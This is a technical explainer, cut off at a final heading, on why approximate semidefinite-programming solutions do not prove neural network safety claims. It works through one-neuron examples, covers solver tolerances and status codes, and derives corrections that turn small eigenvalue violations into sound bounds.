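# Floating-point soundness of semidefinite certificates for neural network safety

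## What does a semidefinite safety certificate claim, and what does a solver return?

Neural network verification means proving what a trained network can and cannot output. For an image classifier, the usual goal is to prove that changing each pixel of a particular picture by less than some fixed amount will not change the label the network assigns. Tests can disprove this but cannot prove it, because the allowed pictures form a continuum. A verifier therefore needs a single argument that covers all of them.

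Many exact methods split on whether each neuron is on or off, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods enclose the network's behaviour in a larger, simpler set and prove the statement for that whole set. Semidefinite programming is one of these faster methods, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi et al., 2025) lists its enclosures among the tightest available. It produces a certificate, which is a list of numbers that makes a certain symmetric matrix M positive semidefinite. This condition, written M ⪰ 0, means that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that M has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the numbers can take a long computation, but verifying them means checking only one matrix.

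The solver that produces these numbers rounds at every step. At the best bound such a method can prove, M has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so a very small error in the numbers can invalidate the proof.

### The network and the claim

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) introduced DeepSDP, the best-known construction of M. The paper considers feed-forward networks, in which an input x₀ passes through m hidden layers and the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer.

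```
xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖ xₖ + bₖ)     for k = 0, …, m−1
f(x₀) = Wₘ xₘ + bₘ
```

Each Wₖ is a weight matrix and each bₖ is a bias vector. Here φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps each coordinate t to max(0, t). All numbers are real and all operations are exact.

The allowed inputs form a box, with each coordinate between a lower and an upper limit. For an image, the limits are each pixel's value minus and plus the permitted change. The safety claim is that the network's outputs stay in a half-space, meaning cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in the box, where c is a fixed vector and d is a fixed number. For a classifier, cᵀf(x) is a rival label's score minus the correct label's score, and d is zero. Each rival label needs its own claim and its own matrix.

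The smallest interesting case has one neuron. Let the network be y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], and let the claim be y ≤ d. The largest output is 1, at x = 1, so the claim is true exactly when d ≥ 1. Because this is clear without a semidefinite program, the example is useful for showing how the semidefinite method works and, later, how it fails.

### Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

The ReLU is hard to reason about because of its kink. DeepSDP removes the function and keeps only a few inequalities that every true input-output pair satisfies. If a neuron receives s and outputs y, then

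```
y(y − s) = 0,     y ≥ s,     y ≥ 0.
```

The equation requires y to be either 0 or s, and the two inequalities require it to be the larger, so together the three conditions describe the ReLU exactly. A box constraint can be written in a similar way, since a coordinate t lies between l and u exactly when (t − l)(u − t) ≥ 0. Ueda and colleagues write the entire verification problem with conditions of this type, called quadratic constraints, including activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits on each neuron's output. This formulation is exact, but the problem is still hard.

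The next step, which control theorists call the S-procedure, introduces the relaxation. The goal is to write the slack of the claim, d − cᵀf(x), as a sum of three kinds of terms: nonnegative multiples of quantities that are nonnegative on every true run of the network, arbitrary multiples of quantities that are zero on every true run, and a leftover quadratic form zᵀMz, where z collects a 1, the input and all the neuron outputs. If M ⪰ 0, every term is nonnegative on every true run, so the slack is too and the claim holds. The coefficients in the sum, called multipliers, are the whole content of the proof.

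In the example z = (1, x, y). Give the box constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 the multiplier γ ≥ 0 and the equation y(y − x) = 0 the multiplier λ, and leave the two linear inequalities out, since they turn out not to be needed. On the graph of the ReLU,

```
d − y = zᵀMz + γ(1 − x²),

         ⎡ d − γ     0     −1/2 ⎤
    M =  ⎢   0       γ     −λ/2 ⎥
         ⎣ −1/2    −λ/2      λ  ⎦
```

To check this, multiply out zᵀMz. It equals d − γ + γx² − y + λy(y − x), and the last term vanishes because y is the ReLU of x. Now put γ = 1/2, λ = 1 and d = 1. The quadratic form becomes

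```
zᵀMz = ½(1 − y)² + ½(x − y)²,
```

a sum of squares, so M ⪰ 0 and the network's output never exceeds 1. The eigenvalues of this M are 0, 1/2 and 3/2. The zero belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), which is the run x = 1, y = 1, where the output touches the bound.

Other multipliers may prove a weaker bound or none at all. With γ = 1 and λ = 2, the smallest d that makes M positive semidefinite is 1.25, and the quadratic form is (x − y)² + (y − ½)². This proves only that y ≤ 1.25. With γ = λ = d = 1, the top-left entry of M is zero and another entry in its row is −1/2, so M is not positive semidefinite. This choice proves nothing, although the claim y ≤ 1 is true, so a failed certificate does not refute a claim. A false claim has no certificate. For d < 1, the form is negative at z = (1, 1, 1), where it equals d − 1 for every γ and λ.

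It is partly luck that the method finds the true maximum here. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, study this very one-neuron problem and write out the same matrix, up to a factor of two. They prove that the semidefinite relaxation gives the exact answer whenever the centre of the input interval is at least minus the neuron's bias. The interval [−1, 1] with zero bias just meets the condition. Stretch it to [−5, 1] and the condition fails. The largest output is still 1, but the best bound that the box and ReLU constraints can then prove is 9/8, through the identity

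```
9/8 − y = ½(y − x/2 − 1)² + ⅛(x + 5)(1 − x)
```

on the graph. The reason for the loss is that M ⪰ 0 requires the quadratic form to be nonnegative for every vector z, including the many that no run of the network produces. Adding the activation bound 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 as a further constraint, y(1 − y) ≥ 0, repairs it, since 1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − y). Activation bounds do a great deal of work in larger networks too, so their correctness matters.

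### From one neuron to a whole network

DeepSDP does the same bookkeeping for any number of layers. Stack the input, the outputs of all hidden layers and a final 1 into one long vector. Every neuron's input is a weighted sum of entries of this vector, and so is the network's output. Fazlyab and colleagues start from three small matrices: P holds the multipliers of the box constraints, Q those of the activation functions, and S the claim. Each of the three is a quadratic form in only some of the quantities, for instance Q in the neurons' inputs and outputs. Multiplying it on both sides by a matrix made of weights, biases and zeros re-expresses it as a quadratic form in the long vector. The results are M_in(P), M_mid(Q) and M_out(S), and the condition for safety is

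```
M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.
```

The sign is the opposite of the one above because Fazlyab and colleagues move the slack to the other side. For the one-neuron example, their sum is −2M with the rows and columns reordered, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The weights are fixed during verification, so the entries of this sum are affine in the multipliers and d. The requirement is therefore a linear matrix inequality, and minimising d subject to it is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which general-purpose solvers exist. One network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested has 2 inputs and 4 hidden layers of 100 neurons, so M is a 403 × 403 matrix, and three multipliers per neuron make 1,200. They also allow a constraint for every pair of neurons, based on the fact that all neurons apply the same function with slope between 0 and 1. For this network, that would add 79,800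 multipliers. In their experiments, constraints on pairs within a layer did not improve the bounds, but constraints on pairs across layers tightened them considerably.

The bounds are true upper limits, but they can be far above the actual maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with an exact mixed-integer method, averaging over 100 random networks with ten inputs. The exact maximum was 1.07 and the DeepSDP bound 1.12 for one hidden layer, and 2.04 and 2.52 for two. They list no exact values for three or more layers. At five layers the DeepSDP bound had grown to 218.8, compared with 3,004.9 for a linear-programming relaxation. Without an exact maximum at that depth, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 218.8 is looseness.

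So far the unknowns have been multipliers, which is the certificate side of the problem. The same program has a second form, the moment side, in which the unknown is a matrix that stands in for all products of network activations. Ueda and colleagues derive it by collecting a 1, the input and every layer's output in a vector v. The matrix vvᵀ contains every product that appears in the quadratic constraints, so the constraints are linear in its entries. The requirement that the matrix have rank one makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it and keeps only positive semidefiniteness. Azuma and colleagues restate DeepSDP as the dual of this problem.

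Any exactly feasible set of multipliers is a proof, even if it is not optimal. A feasible matrix on the moment side does not prove safety, but it shows that no certificate can prove a bound below its objective value. For the interval [−5, 1], one such matrix has 1/4 for x, 4 for x², and 9/8 for y. No input to the network produces these values, but the matrix satisfies every constraint, so 9/8 is the best bound a certificate can prove.

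### Floating-point numbers

Solvers do not calculate with real numbers. The usual format, double precision, stores a number as 53 significant binary digits and a power of two. The values 1/2 and 1 fit exactly, and 1/3 and 1/10 do not. When the exact result of an addition or multiplication does not fit, the processor replaces it by the nearest number that does. Rump (2010), in a long survey of computations that yield mathematically rigorous results, writes the effect of one operation as

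```
exact result = computed result × (1 + ε),     |ε| ≤ u = 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶,
```

with an extra, minute term for products and quotients so close to zero that they fall below the normal range of the format. The number u is the unit roundoff. On current machines this is a guarantee, because the IEEE 754 standard defines the result of each basic operation precisely.

A single rounding is harmless, but in a sum of n terms the errors can build up to roughly n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, which may exceed the true sum if the terms nearly cancel. Rump's textbook example is the root of smaller magnitude of x² + 10⁸x + 1. In double precision, the standard quadratic formula gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, while the correct value is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. A rearranged formula gives the correct digits.

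Repeating a calculation in higher precision is no safeguard either. Rump constructed the expression

```
21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b),     a = 77617, b = 33096,
```

which comes out as about 1.1726 in single, double and extended precision alike. The true value is about −0.8274. Everything before the last fraction adds up to −2, and in all three formats it happens to cancel to 0. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like M is a quantity of the same delicate kind, a small remainder of much larger entries.

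### What comes back from the solver

Most published semidefinite verifiers of this type use an interior-point solver; Fazlyab and colleagues used the commercial solver MOSEK. Such a solver maintains current guesses for the multipliers, d and the moment matrix, along with a separate matrix Z that should equal M. It shortens steps where necessary to keep Z and the moment matrix strictly positive definite. Each iteration solves a large linear system for a direction that should reduce the mismatch between M and Z, the corresponding mismatch on the moment side, and the gap between the two objective values. The optimum lies on the boundary of the positive semidefinite cone, where the matrices are singular, so the iterates approach it from the inside but never reach it.

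The solver therefore stops when it meets a termination criterion. MOSEK's *Conic Optimization* manual explains that finite precision and the need for efficiency make it generally impossible to solve the underlying model exactly. MPF Optimization Laboratory's *Mathematical Background*, the documentation of an open-source interior-point solver, gives a typical criterion. The solver computes three relative residuals, which are the errors remaining in the two sets of constraints and in the condition linking them at an optimum, each divided by the size of the data or of the objective. It stops with the status "Optimal" when all three fall below a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default.

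A solver returns numbers and a status report. In a customer post, MOSEK (2019) divides the report into a response code, which shows whether the run ended in an error; a termination code, which gives the reason for stopping; and a problem status, which classifies the problem itself. For the one-neuron example, a run might return γ = 0.5000000021, λ = 1.0000000009 and d = 1.0000000005, with residuals of around 10⁻⁹ and the status "optimal". These digits are invented but typical. If d were instead 0.9999999995, the residuals and status could look the same, but the claim would be false at x = 1.

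### Three things that have to be true

Rump's design principle for rigorous computing is to formulate a theorem and then use the computer to verify its assumptions. Here the theorem is the S-procedure, whose proof is a few lines of undisputed algebra. The only risks are that its assumptions don't hold or that it describes something other than the network being certified.

One assumption is that M is exactly positive semidefinite at the returned multipliers. The solver's Z is positive definite, but M differs from Z by a residual. The solver's reported status depends on a tolerance, so it does not prove that M's smallest eigenvalue is nonnegative.

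It also has to be the right M. The multipliers may be fine and the matrix exactly positive semidefinite while one of the constraints behind it is false. Take the single neuron on [−1, 1] again and suppose that a faulty calculation reports the activation bound y ≤ 0.9. Then

```
0.9 − y = (10/9)(0.9 − y)² + (10/9)·y(0.9 − y),
```

which is a flawless certificate, in exact arithmetic, for the false claim y ≤ 0.9. Verifiers compute activation bounds in a separate step before the semidefinite program: Fazlyab and colleagues by pushing intervals through the layers, Ueda and colleagues with a tool named α-CROWN. If that step rounds in the wrong direction, a bound can come out slightly too tight. Assembling M involves rounding too, since a product of a weight and a multiplier rarely fits in 53 binary digits. Plain slips count as well. In their lemma for ReLU constraints on a restricted input region,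 Fazlyab and colleagues print one block of Q without the multipliers λ on its diagonal, though their general lemma has them. Copied into a program, that version would leave a zero in the bottom-right corner of the one-neuron M, and no choice of multipliers could then make the matrix positive semidefinite. This slip costs a proof. Another might create one.

Finally, the f in the theorem maps real numbers to real numbers without error, whereas the program that runs rounds after nearly every operation and so computes a slightly different function. M ⪰ 0 alone gives no information about that second function.

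## Is an approximately satisfied matrix inequality a proof?

No. The S-procedure needs M to be exactly positive semidefinite, and a matrix that misses by a little can support a false claim. Take the single neuron y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1] again and claim slightly too much, namely y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁸. The claim is false, because the output at x = 1 is 1. Keep the good multipliers γ = 1/2 and λ = 1. Only the top-left entry of M changes, from 1/2 to 1/2 − 2×10⁻⁸, and

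```
zᵀMz = −2×10⁻⁸  at z = (1, 1, 1),     smallest eigenvalue of M ≈ −2×10⁻⁸ / 3 ≈ −6.7×10⁻⁹.
```

The 3 is the squared length of z. A program that accepts M whenever its smallest computed eigenvalue is above −10⁻⁸ will accept this matrix, and therefore a false theorem.

With a smaller tolerance, some false claims still pass. For example, a threshold of −10⁻⁹ admits the claim y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ in the same way. The choice of multipliers doesn't cause this, because every matrix for a false claim has a negative eigenvalue, and any positive tolerance admits some such matrices.

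### What solvers count as success

An interior-point solver doesn't test the eigenvalues of M at all. What it checks about M is the mismatch with its own positive definite matrix Z. The manual of MOSEK defines three tests, each with its own tolerance ε. Write C for the part of M that contains no unknowns, which in the example is −1/2 in two entries and zero elsewhere. The test on the certificate side is

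```
largest entry of |M − Z|  ≤  ε · (1 + largest entry of |C|).
```

The second test does the same for the equations on the moment side, relative to their right-hand sides. The third measures the difference between the two objective values, relative to their size when that size exceeds 1.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the false claim passes the first test. The allowed mismatch is 1.5×10⁻⁸ per entry, and adding just 2.3×10⁻⁹ to every entry of M gives a positive definite Z. A user who computes the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's Z will therefore see a positive number and learn nothing about M. The reporting rules of the DIMACS solver challenge suggest a more useful measure for codes that do not store Z. One recomputes the matrix from the multipliers, so that the equations hold up to rounding, and then computes its smallest eigenvalue. The whole error then appears in that one number, the violation.

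A solver can report "optimal" for solutions that meet different tolerances. MOSEK's default gap tolerance for conic problems is 10⁻⁸ (*Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)*). If the solver cannot reach its prescribed accuracy, it multiplies all tolerances by 1,000 and tests again. A solution that passes this second test also gets the status "optimal", so its gap may meet a tolerance of only 10⁻⁵. Modelling software can also change the tolerances. CVX, a MATLAB tool that translates problems for several solvers, sets MOSEK's conic tolerances to about 1.49×10⁻⁸ by default and to about 1.35×10⁻⁶ in its "low" setting (Adamaszek 2019, *setting mosek precision*). CVX then prints "Solved", or "Solved/Inaccurate" when the solver has reached only a second, looser precision.

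SeDuMi, an older interior-point solver, reports the difference more explicitly. *Addendum to the SeDuMi User Guide Version 1.1* (Pólik, 2005) lists a desired accuracy of 10⁻⁸ and a fallback of 10⁻³. An error code of 0 means the solver reached the desired accuracy, 1 means it reached only the fallback, and 2 means it failed completely. A script that treats codes 0 and 1 alike will accept solutions up to 100,000 times less accurate.

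SDPT3, another MATLAB solver, returns a single code, where 0 means successful termination. In *VSDP*, Härter, Jansson and Lange (2012) run it on a tiny linear program whose optimum is 8. (Their manual prints the optimum as 12, but its own optimal solution gives 8.) The run ends with code 0 and objective values of 8.000000026 and 7.999999987, which are excellent approximations but not the exact optimum.

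First-order solvers avoid the large new linear system that an interior-point method solves at each iteration, but their solutions are usually accurate to fewer digits. SCS is the standard example. According to *Package 'scs'* on CRAN, the archive of R packages, its R interface stops at relative and absolute tolerances of 10⁻⁴ and uses the flag 1 for "solved" and 2 for "solved inaccurately". For the single neuron, a result with d = 0.9999 could be flagged as "solved".

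Requesting more digits from the solver often fails. MOSEK's manual says that its default tolerances are set so that much better accuracy is out of reach for most practical problems, and that tightening them is usually not worthwhile. Härter and colleagues note that solvers also occasionally report a feasible problem as infeasible, or the reverse. If a verifier fixes d and checks only whether multipliers exist, a false report of infeasibility makes it miss a proof, and a false report of feasibility produces an unsupported safety claim.

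### How a relative tolerance hides an absolute error

Nguyễn (2024), in *Which numerical value is consider as zero is mosek*, asked which numbers the solver treats as zero. Erling Andersen of MOSEK replied that the tolerances control error relative to the size of the problem data, not absolute error. This matters because a safety claim is an absolute statement.

Suppose we add 10,000 to the neuron's output, so that the network computes max(0, x) + 10,000 and its largest output is 10,001. This changes only a bias and makes the problem no harder. But C now contains the entry −10,000, so the test with ε = 10⁻⁸ allows a mismatch of 10⁻⁸ × 10,001, or about 10⁻⁴, in every entry. With γ = 1/2, λ = 1 and d = 10,000.9999, the top-left entry of M is 10⁻⁴ below the value that would make M positive semidefinite, yet the test passes. The certified bound is 10⁻⁴ too low, an error 5,000 times that of the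 first example at the same nominal tolerance. Subtracting the constant before calling the solver would remove the effect here. In a real network, the large entries of C come from the last layer's weights and biases, and not all of them can be removed by shifting.

Matrix size adds to this, because the test checks individual entries while the proof depends on eigenvalues. If every entry of an n × n matrix may be off by r, the smallest eigenvalue may be off by n·r. For the 403 × 403 matrix of the DeepSDP network with four hidden layers, errors of 10⁻⁸ per entry can lower the smallest eigenvalue by 4×10⁻⁶.

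A small residual also says little about how close the reported optimum is to the true one. A reply to confused physicist (2013), in *basic question*, a forum thread about SeDuMi's numerical errors, gives an example with two unknowns. Minimise y subject to

```
⎡ x  1 ⎤
⎣ 1  y ⎦  ⪰ 0,     x = 10⁻⁹.
```

The matrix condition requires xy ≥ 1, so with x = 10⁻⁹ the minimum of y is 10⁹. An error of about 10⁻⁹ in the equation for x is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but it can change this minimum greatly. If x comes out as 10⁻¹⁶, the minimum becomes 10¹⁶. If x comes out as 2×10⁻⁹, it becomes 5×10⁸, half the true value. The poster hoped for a textbook result that would rule out such cases from simple properties of the problem. Such results need additional information, usually a bound on the size of the solution, which a residual doesn't provide.

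### Which of the two solutions can be a proof

An interior-point solver returns both primal and dual values, but only the multipliers can be a proof, and users often look at the other values instead. Once someone has rebuilt M from the multipliers and shown that M is exactly positive semidefinite and the inequality multipliers are nonnegative, it doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers or which status it printed.

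The solver maximises on the moment side, so a matrix that is feasible but not optimal gives too low a value. For the single neuron, the run x = 0.9 gives a feasible matrix, and a solver that stopped there would report 0.9 even though the output can reach 1. An upper bound from the moment side requires the exact maximum, and proving that a value is the maximum requires multipliers that attain the same value. The moment-side "optimal value" is therefore an estimate of the bound that the relaxation could prove.

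In practice the estimate may be too high or too low, because the iterates are not exactly feasible. According to MOSEK's manual, its method approaches primal feasibility, dual feasibility and optimality at the same rate, so a run that stops early is very unlikely to have a feasible primal or dual solution.

Solver terminology can cause confusion. The problem with the unknown matrix and the equations is usually called "primal" and the linear matrix inequality "dual", so a verifier that states its relaxation on the moment side, as Ueda and colleagues do, gets the moment value as its main result. The same solve also produces the multipliers. SeDuMi, for instance, returns the vectors x and y, and for a moment problem in its standard form y holds the multipliers. To obtain a proof, the verifier should discard x and check y.

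### An exact answer to a nearby problem

These errors can be read more charitably. *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization* (Lasserre and Magron, 2018) studies polynomial minimisation. To prove that a polynomial f never falls below λ, one writes f − λ as zᵀXz, where z is a vector of monomials such as 1, x and x², and X ⪰ 0. This makes f − λ a sum of squares. The matrix X corresponds to M, and the solver looks for the largest λ.

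Lasserre and Magron model an inaccurate solver with two numbers, ε and η. The equations that match the coefficients of f need hold only to within ε, X need only satisfy X ⪰ −ηI, and all other calculations are exact. They work out the dual of this loosened problem and show, under a condition that rules out a duality gap, that the solver is solving an ordinary problem exactly, with f replaced by a nearby polynomial. When η = 0, this is the polynomial that gives the best bound among those with coefficients within ε of f's. By a minimax theorem, the value is then the same as if the user had asked for a solution robust to errors of size ε in the coefficients, so the solver performs "robust optimization" even though the user did not request it.

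The same calculation takes a few lines for the single neuron. Loosen M ⪰ 0 to M ⪰ −ηI and minimise d. The vector (1, 1, 1) forces d ≥ 1 − 3η, and the multipliers γ = 1/2 − 2η and λ = 1 − 2η attain it. The value 1 − 3η is also the exact maximum of

```
y − η(1 + x² + y²)
```

over the runs of the network, for small η. So the loosened problem gives a tight and correct bound for a slightly different function, which lies below the network's output everywhere.

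The direction of the change is the trouble. The solver chooses the neighbour that gives the most favourable value, and the original problem is among the candidates, so in this model the tolerance can only make a bound look better than it is. For a safety claim this is the unsafe direction. Minimising d makes it worse, because the minimiser uses up all the tolerance it gets. (A real run may stop on either side of the optimum, since it also has a gap.)

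Lasserre and Magron's main example shows how far this can go. The Motzkin polynomial

```
f = 1/27 + x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 1)
```

is never negative, and it is zero at four points. But f − λ is not a sum of squares for any λ, so the exact semidefinite program has no solution and proves no bound whatsoever. They embedded f in a problem of higher degree and ran SDPA, an interior-point solver, in double precision with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. It reported a lower bound of −1.81×10⁻⁴, and from its solution they recovered all four minimisers. The equations failed by less than 10⁻⁸ per coefficient. With a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ in high-precision arithmetic, the "lower bound" fell to −18.3 and they could no longer extract the minimisers. They then added a sum of even monomials with coefficient 10⁻⁸ to f, solved again in high precision, and got the four minimisers back, which is strong support for the model.

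The first bound happens to be true, since f ≥ 0. It still isn't a theorem that the method proved, because no certificate for it exists. In a second example the answer itself is wrong:

```
f(x) = (x − 100)² ((x − 1)² + 10⁻³/99²)
```

This polynomial has its minimum, 0, at x = 100 and takes the value 10⁻³ at x = 1. The double-precision solver returned x ≈ 0.9999, and the high-precision solver returned 99.16. The model explains the difference, because a change of 10⁻⁷ in the coefficient of x⁴ is negligible at x = 1 but adds 10 at x = 100, so the neighbouring polynomial has its minimum near x = 1.

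For verification, the model supports using the solver as a source of good guesses. Approximate multipliers are a sensible place to start looking for exact ones, and an approximate moment matrix may point to an input worth testing. The model is also useful when the data are uncertain, but a verifier's claim is about a trained network whose weights are specific stored numbers. The model doesn't supply a correction to apply afterwards either. Lasserre and Magron say that, to their knowledge, no modern solver lets the user impose η, and that the link between SDPA's settings and η is not straightforward.

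### Wrong answers in practice

Wrong certificates have turned up in program analysis, which uses the same methods. To show that a loop's variables never leave some region, an analyst looks for a polynomial p such that p ≥ 0 is an invariant, meaning that it holds at every starting point and still holds after each pass. Both requirements are written as sum-of-squares conditions, and a semidefinite solver finds the coefficients of p.

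Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, opens with a loop of two assignments. The starting points satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5², and each pass sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then x₂ to −x₁. The optimisation procedure returned

```
p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷x₂⁴,
```

next to which Roux puts the remark "Can yield incorrect results without warning." This polynomial is easy to test by hand. Start at x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, which is inside the disc and gives p ≈ 3.4. Three passes lead to (1.124, −1.124), (−1.262, 1.262) and (−1.594, 1.594), and at the last point p ≈ −2.4. The region that was supposed to contain every run does not contain this one, which in fact goes off to infinity. An error this large is different in kind from the 2×10⁻⁸ of the first example.

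Roux's second case is an invariant that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published for a loop with a branch. It has degree six and 28 coefficients. Roux formally proves some invariants of this sort but classes this one as incorrect. Nobody can see the error by looking at the coefficients, and the solver's output did not indicate it.

In neural network verification, the evidence so far concerns tools that do not use semidefinite programming. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit rounding in a complete verifier, one that should in theory always reach the right answer. They constructed networks that were not robust, including one with a hidden backdoor, which the verifier passed because of the floating-point arithmetic in its mixed-integer solver.

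Current tools still make such errors without an attacker. In their July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested verifiers on nine instances from a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. Each instance asks whether a network with one hidden layer has an input that breaks its specification. They gave each tool five minutes and switched off the attack routines, which search for such an input directly before any proof begins. On two of the smallest instances, NeuralSAT, Marabou and their own solver JET all reported that a counterexample exists. PyRAT, running on a graphics processor, declared both networks safe. α,β-CROWN declared both safe on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor it declared one safe and left the other undecided.

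PyRAT's CPU version rounds every bound outwards and so should be sound, but it timed out on both and settled only one of the nine instances. JET also rounds outwards and gave no wrong answers, but it decided only those two instances and timed out on the other seven, so the test did not show it proving a network safe. The sample is very small, and the paper calls its results preliminary. The paper also notes that α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition itself, where it ran with a mixed-integer solver and attacks. An attack that finds a counterexample prevents a false proof on that instance, but it does not make the proofs on the remaining instances any sounder.

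Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, returned a solution to a system of trigonometric equations that fell outside an interval solver's guaranteed intervals, but only by about 10⁻¹⁴. All numerical solutions are inexact to about this degree, and the experiment doesn't show that the error changed a verdict.

### When a small error is harmless

Numerical error probably doesn't change the conclusion of a great many certificates. If the solver bounds a rival label's score at 0.7 below the correct one, for example, an error in the eighth decimal place cannot turn the rival into the winner. But this argument assumes that the error is that small, and the solver's output doesn't establish its size.

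The argument is a proof only if three conditions hold. First, M must be rebuilt from the multipliers and its violation rigorously bounded, because the tolerance limits only a relative mismatch with another matrix. Second, the multipliers of inequality constraints must be nonnegative. If a solver returns γ = −10⁻¹², the term γ(1 − x²) is negative on part of the box, and replacing γ by zero changes M. Third, the activations need a proven bound, because the slack must exceed the violation times the squared length of z.

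The size of the activations can matter a good deal. If all 402 activations and inputs in the DeepSDP example could reach 10 in absolute value and every entry of M were off by 10⁻⁸, the errors would add up to 10⁻⁸ × 4,021², or about 0.16, in the worst case. A slack of 0.7 would be enough to absorb this, but 0.1 would not. The real loss will usually be much smaller because errors rarely all point the same way, but a certificate is supposed to hold in every case.

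Not all published results have large slack. Verifiers often report the largest perturbation they can certify for an image, which they find by enlarging the perturbation until the proof fails. The slack at that point is close to zero by construction, so an error of 10⁻⁸ may decide the result.

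## How can a small violation be turned into a correct bound?

On every run of the network, the slack of a claim, d − cᵀf(x), equals zᵀMz plus terms that are zero or nonnegative. Suppose a verifier has proved that the smallest eigenvalue of M is at least −v, where v is a small positive number. (Rounding affects that proof too, and it needs a method of its own.) Then zᵀMz ≥ −v‖z‖² for every vector z, so the output can exceed d by at most v‖z‖². Every entry of z except the constant 1 has proven limits l and u, which gives

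```
‖z‖² ≤ R² = 1 + Σ max(l², u²)     and therefore     cᵀf(x) ≤ d + vR².
```

The verifier gives up d and publishes the slightly larger number d + vR².

For the false claim y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁸ about the single neuron, v is about 6.7×10⁻⁹. Both x and y have absolute value at most 1, so R² = 3 and the correction 3v is about 2×10⁻⁸. Adding it raises the bound to about 1 + 4×10⁻¹⁶. The corrected bound can't be below 1, because it is proven to hold and the output does reach 1. For the invented solver output with d = 0.9999999995 from the first section, v is about 1.7×10⁻¹⁰, and adding 3v also brings the bound back to 1.

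The correction is barely larger than necessary here because the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue is close to (1, 1, 1), which is a real run of the network and also the longest z that the limits allow. In a large network, this eigenvector probably doesn't resemble any run, in which case the correction loosens the bound to cover something that can't happen.

The correction is often small enough to accept anyway. With 1,000 activations in [0, 10], R² is 100,001, and a violation of 10⁻⁸ loosens the bound by about 10⁻³, which is negligible if a rival label trails by 0.7. Computing the smallest eigenvalue can also give a smaller correction than inferring it from the size of the entries. The worst-case loss of 0.16 for the 403 × 403 DeepSDP matrix assumed that all the entry errors push the smallest eigenvalue in the same direction. If their signs are random, the eigenvalues move by roughly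 2√403 × 10⁻⁸, or 4×10⁻⁷, and the loss is about 0.016.

### Negative multipliers come first

The correction is valid only if the inequality constraints have nonnegative multipliers. A slightly negative one can do damage that the eigenvalues of M don't reveal. Take the single neuron again, include the constraint y ≥ 0 with multiplier η, and write ε for 2×10⁻⁸. Suppose the solver returns

```
η = −ε,     γ = (1 − ε)/2,     λ = 1 − ε,     d = 1 − ε.
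```

Then M is exactly 1 − ε times the correct certificate matrix from the first section. M is positive semidefinite, so v is zero and the correction adds nothing. But the claim y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁸ is still false.

The remedy is to set the negative multiplier η to zero and then rebuild M from the updated multipliers. The two entries of M that link the 1 with y move from −(1 − ε)/2 to −1/2, the smallest eigenvalue drops to about −6.7×10⁻⁹, and the correction returns the bound to 1. A program that measures v before removing the negative multiplier uses the wrong matrix. Multipliers of equations, such as λ, do not need this step.

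### Raising only the multipliers that need it

The quantity vR² can also be read as a change of multipliers. Write aᵢ for the larger of |lᵢ| and |uᵢ|. The limit |zᵢ| ≤ aᵢ is itself a quadratic constraint, aᵢ² − zᵢ² ≥ 0. An extra multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 on this constraint adds tᵢ to the i-th diagonal entry of M and subtracts tᵢaᵢ² from the top-left entry. Raising d by t₀ + Σ tᵢaᵢ² makes up for the subtraction and adds t₀ on top. The new matrix is M plus a diagonal matrix with entries t₀, t₁, …, tₙ. If it is positive semidefinite, then

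```
cᵀf(x) ≤ d + t₀ + Σ tᵢ aᵢ².
```

Setting every tᵢ to v gives vR² again, so the simple correction already produces new multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality. Unequal tᵢ can produce multipliers that loosen the bound less.

How much less the per-coordinate correction loosens the bound depends on the ranges. If the single-neuron network has a second input w in [−1,000, 1,000] that doesn't affect the output, M gains a row and a column of zeros and its violation stays at 6.7×10⁻⁹. But R² rises from 3 to 1,000,003, so the simple correction loosens the bound by 0.0067. Only the other three coordinates need correcting, and setting tᵢ = v for those and zero for w makes the new matrix positive semidefinite and gives a bound of 1.

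In a real network, we don't know in advance which coordinates need correction. A reasonable default is to measure each coordinate in units of its own range. Let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, a₁, …, aₙ. If the smallest eigenvalue of SMS is at least −w, the loss is at most w(n + 1), because every rescaled coordinate lies in [−1, 1]. In the example, this gives 1.000000007. Finding the best tᵢ is another semidefinite program, but it doesn't need an accurate solution. Poor choices loosen the bound, but the final check that the new matrix is positive semidefinite ensures that the bound is still correct.

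Centring the variables before calling the solver also helps. A neuron output in [0, 10] can be written as 5 + w, where |w| ≤ 5. If the verifier uses w as the variable, R² for 1,000 such neurons falls from 100,001 to 25,001, and the same violation requires a correction about a quarter as large.

### The theorem for general semidefinite programs

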